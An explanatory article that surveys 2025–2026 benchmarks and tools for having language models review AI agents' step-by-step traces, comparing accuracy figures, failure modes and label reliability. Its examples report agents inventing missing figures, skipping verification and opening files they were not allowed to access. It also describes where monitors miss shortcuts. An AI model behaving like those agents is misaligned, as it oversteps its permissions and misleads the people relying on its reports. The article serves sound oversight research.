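*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a test on agents' own mistakes, built from 1,000 traces from five models. The tasks involved answering questions, using tools and serving customers, and some came from a version of τ-bench. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as either correct and useful, neutral or exploratory, or wrong. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

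Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the same steps. The table shows how often some of these models agreed with the human labels, and how often they identified the first wrong step. A model also got credit on the second measure if neither it nor the human labellers found a wrong step.

| Reviewer | Agreement on all steps | First wrong step identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 81.6% | 65.8% |
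| Kimi K2.5 (thinking) | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (thinking) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the published step counts, a program that called every step correct would match people's judgments a little over 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched them only modestly more often, and Llama matched them less often.

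Fan and colleagues describe five common mistakes, without counting them:

- Reviewers missed small factual errors and broken rules, especially in long messages.
- They missed logical errors, such as a muddled cause and effect or a failed action that the agent kept repeating.
- They missed subtle misuse of tools.
- They condemned correct steps by reading too much into a rule or inventing a constraint.
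- They misjudged exploration, which can be reasonable, wasteful or essential depending on the task.

Exploration is hard to judge partly because its value may only become clear later. A search that finds nothing might rule out a possibility or just waste a step. Fan and colleagues examined two models' errors in detail, and both models leaned towards calling steps correct. When looking for brittle reasoning, this bias is worse than the opposite one because a brittle success already looks fine.

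On the longest quarter of the traces in each set of tasks, the models' agreement on all steps fell by about 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy on the first wrong step fell by 11 to 22 points. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell relatively little with thinking on, but much more with it off.

Human labellers marked 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs as wrong, depending on the set of tasks, so even these runs contain faults for a reviewer to find. But a high score on this test doesn't show that a reviewer can detect shortcuts, because a step counts as correct if it is factually right and moves the task forward. A shortcut that works can therefore earn the top label, and the puzzle rule about the second-smallest colour code might well have done so.

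### Longer traces and newer models

TRAIL requires more of the reviewer, which has to give each error's category as well as its location. Deshpande and colleagues marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents working on GAIA questions and SWE-bench bugs. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool results, poor choices of tool and badly formatted output.
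- System execution errors include missing permissions, rate limits and timeouts.
- Planning and coordination errors include losing track of earlier information, repeating tool calls and drifting away from the task.

Bad formatting and failure to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors, so a large part of the test has little to do with brittle reasoning. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the step and the category of 18.3% of the errors in the GAIA traces and 5.0% of those in the SWE-bench traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

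A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. The team works for Deepchecks, whose own system has GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and then adds some checks on the whole run.

| Reviewer | Right step, GAIA | Right step and category, GAIA | Right step, SWE-bench | Right step and category, SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
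| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace at once | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace at once | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The newer models were no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding errors in a whole trace, but GPT-5.4 did much better when it worked step by step. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method, rather than the model, limits performance.

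Some of that gap may come from the scoring. The location score is the share of flagged steps that annotators had also marked, which is a kind of precision, so a reviewer can score well and still miss many errors. Annotators had marked errors in about 39% of the steps in the GAIA traces and 19% in the SWE-bench traces, so flagging steps at random would score about the same. All three newer models scored lower than that when they read the whole trace. Their judgement seems unlikely to have been worse than chance. They may have miscopied the long codes that identify each step, a problem that largely disappears when the software presents one step at a time.

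Finding one particular mistake in a long run is still hard. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps, then tested six models as reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best result was 26.8% on coding runs and 32.3% on runs in which the agent operated a computer. When judging whole runs, all six models either flagged too many sound ones or missed too many failures.

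Other recent results are similar. In *CatchBench* (2026), eight of eleven models each named the decisive mistake in 33% to 45% of 126 failed runs. *DeFA* (2026), a method that uses about nine model calls per trace, scored 52.7% on one set of failed runs but only 17.2% on those with 33 steps or more. None of these tests included the strongest current models, which may do better.

Training a reviewer on labelled steps seems to help. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, located mistakes better than the six much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, the success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This gain doesn't show that Scout can predict how an agent will do on changed inputs, because the attempts were all at the same task.

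### Three ways to build a reviewer

One approach is to give a capable model the whole trace and have it look for anything odd. FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes how the company does this with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. One of its agents had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November. The agent found data only for October, took the highest price from that data and stopped. Claude Code detected the gap when it had a written guide to common faults, but not without it.

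This fault is very close to brittle reasoning. If the price had happened to peak in October, the agent would have been right. But FutureSearch's guide tells Claude Code where to find the correct answers to the test questions, so Claude Code could learn that the result was wrong before looking for the reason. It wouldn't have had that clue if the agent had been lucky. An earlier version based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 too often believed agents that said they had found the right answer. FutureSearch considers the new version far better but gives no figures for missed faults or false alarms.

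AgentPex, which has a narrower scope, turns the agent's written instructions into a list of rules, predicts the steps the task should need, and has GPT-5 mini check the trace against both. For one airline task, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions.

In that task, a customer called Sophia asked the agent to cancel duplicate bookings. It cancelled the right two and passed. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent told Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke the airline's rule against subjective comments. A more serious objection was that the agent didn't look up the bookings again afterwards. If a cancellation had failed without an error message, the agent would still have told Sophia that it had worked.

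AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks. However, 449 of the 723 violations recorded across all of Claude's runs were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Fan and colleagues told their reviewers to accept this, so the two projects would classify the most common violation differently. The rarer violations matter more for brittle reasoning. They include 30 skipped verifications and 11 sums that the agent did without the required calculator, which does no harm unless the agent gets one wrong.

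In *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), software records what an agent searched for, opened and cited, then compares this with a "contract" that lists what the agent had to check and what it was allowed to see. The method uses neither an LLM judge nor the reasoning text. The software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. The same trace and contract always produce the same score.

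In one test, an agent had to find out whether anyone had created a certain page in a simulated company's files. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that nobody had created it. Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval gave it zero for correctness and marked it down because the agent hadn't checked. The comparison is unfair to the two models because they saw only the question and the answer, not the trace.

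The agent's answer was also wrong, as it was in Flynt's two other detailed examples, so an ordinary outcome test would have caught all three. GroundEval should be more useful when the answer is right. If the page hadn't existed, the agent would have been right without looking, and only the record of what it opened would have shown the problem.

Fixed checks detect only the faults their rules cover. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every refund issued without an eligibility check but none of the invented promises, because no rule covered the text of the reply.

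### Which design would catch a shortcut

Nobody appears to have tried all three designs on the same traces. The table gives my estimate of how each would handle three faults from earlier cases.

| Fault | Open-ended reading | Rules from the instructions | Checks on recorded actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent refunds an order without checking eligibility | Probably caught | Caught if the instructions require the check | Caught if the contract requires the check |
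| A puzzle solver returns the second-smallest colour code instead of the middle colour | Caught if the reader thinks of an input that breaks the rule | Missed | Missed |
| An agent picks the supplier listed first but argues from price and delivery times | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |

An argument can rely on a shortcut while following every instruction and including all the required evidence. Only the open-ended reader has much chance of questioning such an argument, but this design has the least published evidence of accuracy. Reading step by step helped a lot on TRAIL but might not help here, because each step of the supplier argument can be sound.

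An open-ended reviewer that can run code can run experiments as well as read the trace. Claude Code simulated more of the agent's steps with modified prompts when FutureSearch asked it to explain the October mistake and suggest a fix. Such a reviewer could also reverse the list of suppliers and run the agent again, but it would need a reason to suspect the order of the list, or enough computing power to try many such changes routinely.

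### Reviewing the reviewer

A language model that reviews another model's reasoning can also make mistakes, so it seems to need a reviewer too, and so on without end. In one of the TRAIL traces, for example, an agent couldn't find two figures and invented them. GPT-5.4 gave the final step a suitably low score of 2 out of 5, but its written explanation praised the answer for giving the figures correctly. A developer who read only the explanation would have thought the figures were right.

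Instead of checking every review, people can measure the AI reviewer on a sample with trusted labels, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend, and then use it on the rest. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) follows this approach. The researchers tested several models against human step labels, chose GPT-5.5 as their reviewer, and judged the smaller models not yet good enough.

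Testing AI reviewers against human labels only works if the labels are reliable. Fan and colleagues' two labellers agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen suggestions from three AI models, which could have made their answers more alike. When a separate group labelled 100 of the traces without suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Gemini 3 Flash's 81.6% is close to that group's result, so these labels may not be able to measure much further improvement on single steps.

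TRAIL's labels are less reliable. Reviewers changed the labels on only about 5% of the steps they rechecked, but Madvil and colleagues found clear inconsistencies. In one trace, an agent kept making the same malformed request to scroll down a page. The annotators attributed the error to the tool's step twice and then to the model's step twice, so an AI reviewer that always chose the model's step would have lost marks on the first two.

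Many validation studies are also very small. For AgentPex, people checked 13 flagged violations and found all 13 correct. With so few checked, about a fifth of all flags could still be wrong, and checking flags can't reveal missed violations. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge's scores with human scores on 30 traces. The average correlation was 0.57, but it was only 0.39 for scores of how well an agent explored alternatives and backed out of mistakes. Exploration was also a weak point for Fan and colleagues' reviewers.

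Removing the language model doesn't remove the need for checking. GroundEval's formula is

final score = (*w*₁ × answer score + *w*₂ × evidence score) × (1 − *v*)²

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights and *v* is the rate of access violations. In one example, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the answer scored 0 and the evidence scored 0.384. Without a penalty, the total is 0.230. The agent had opened files it wasn't allowed to see and committed seven violations, so the final score should be lower, but Flynt reports exactly 0.230. Either the software didn't apply the penalty or the example contains a mistake.

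A researcher can test a reviewer without relying on anyone's opinion of a trace, either by planting the faults, as Mohammadi did, or by changing the inputs to see whether the agent fails as the reviewer predicted. In FutureSearch's example, the researcher could give the agent one set of prices that peaks in October and another that peaks in June. If the agent still looks only at October, it will get the first right and the second wrong.
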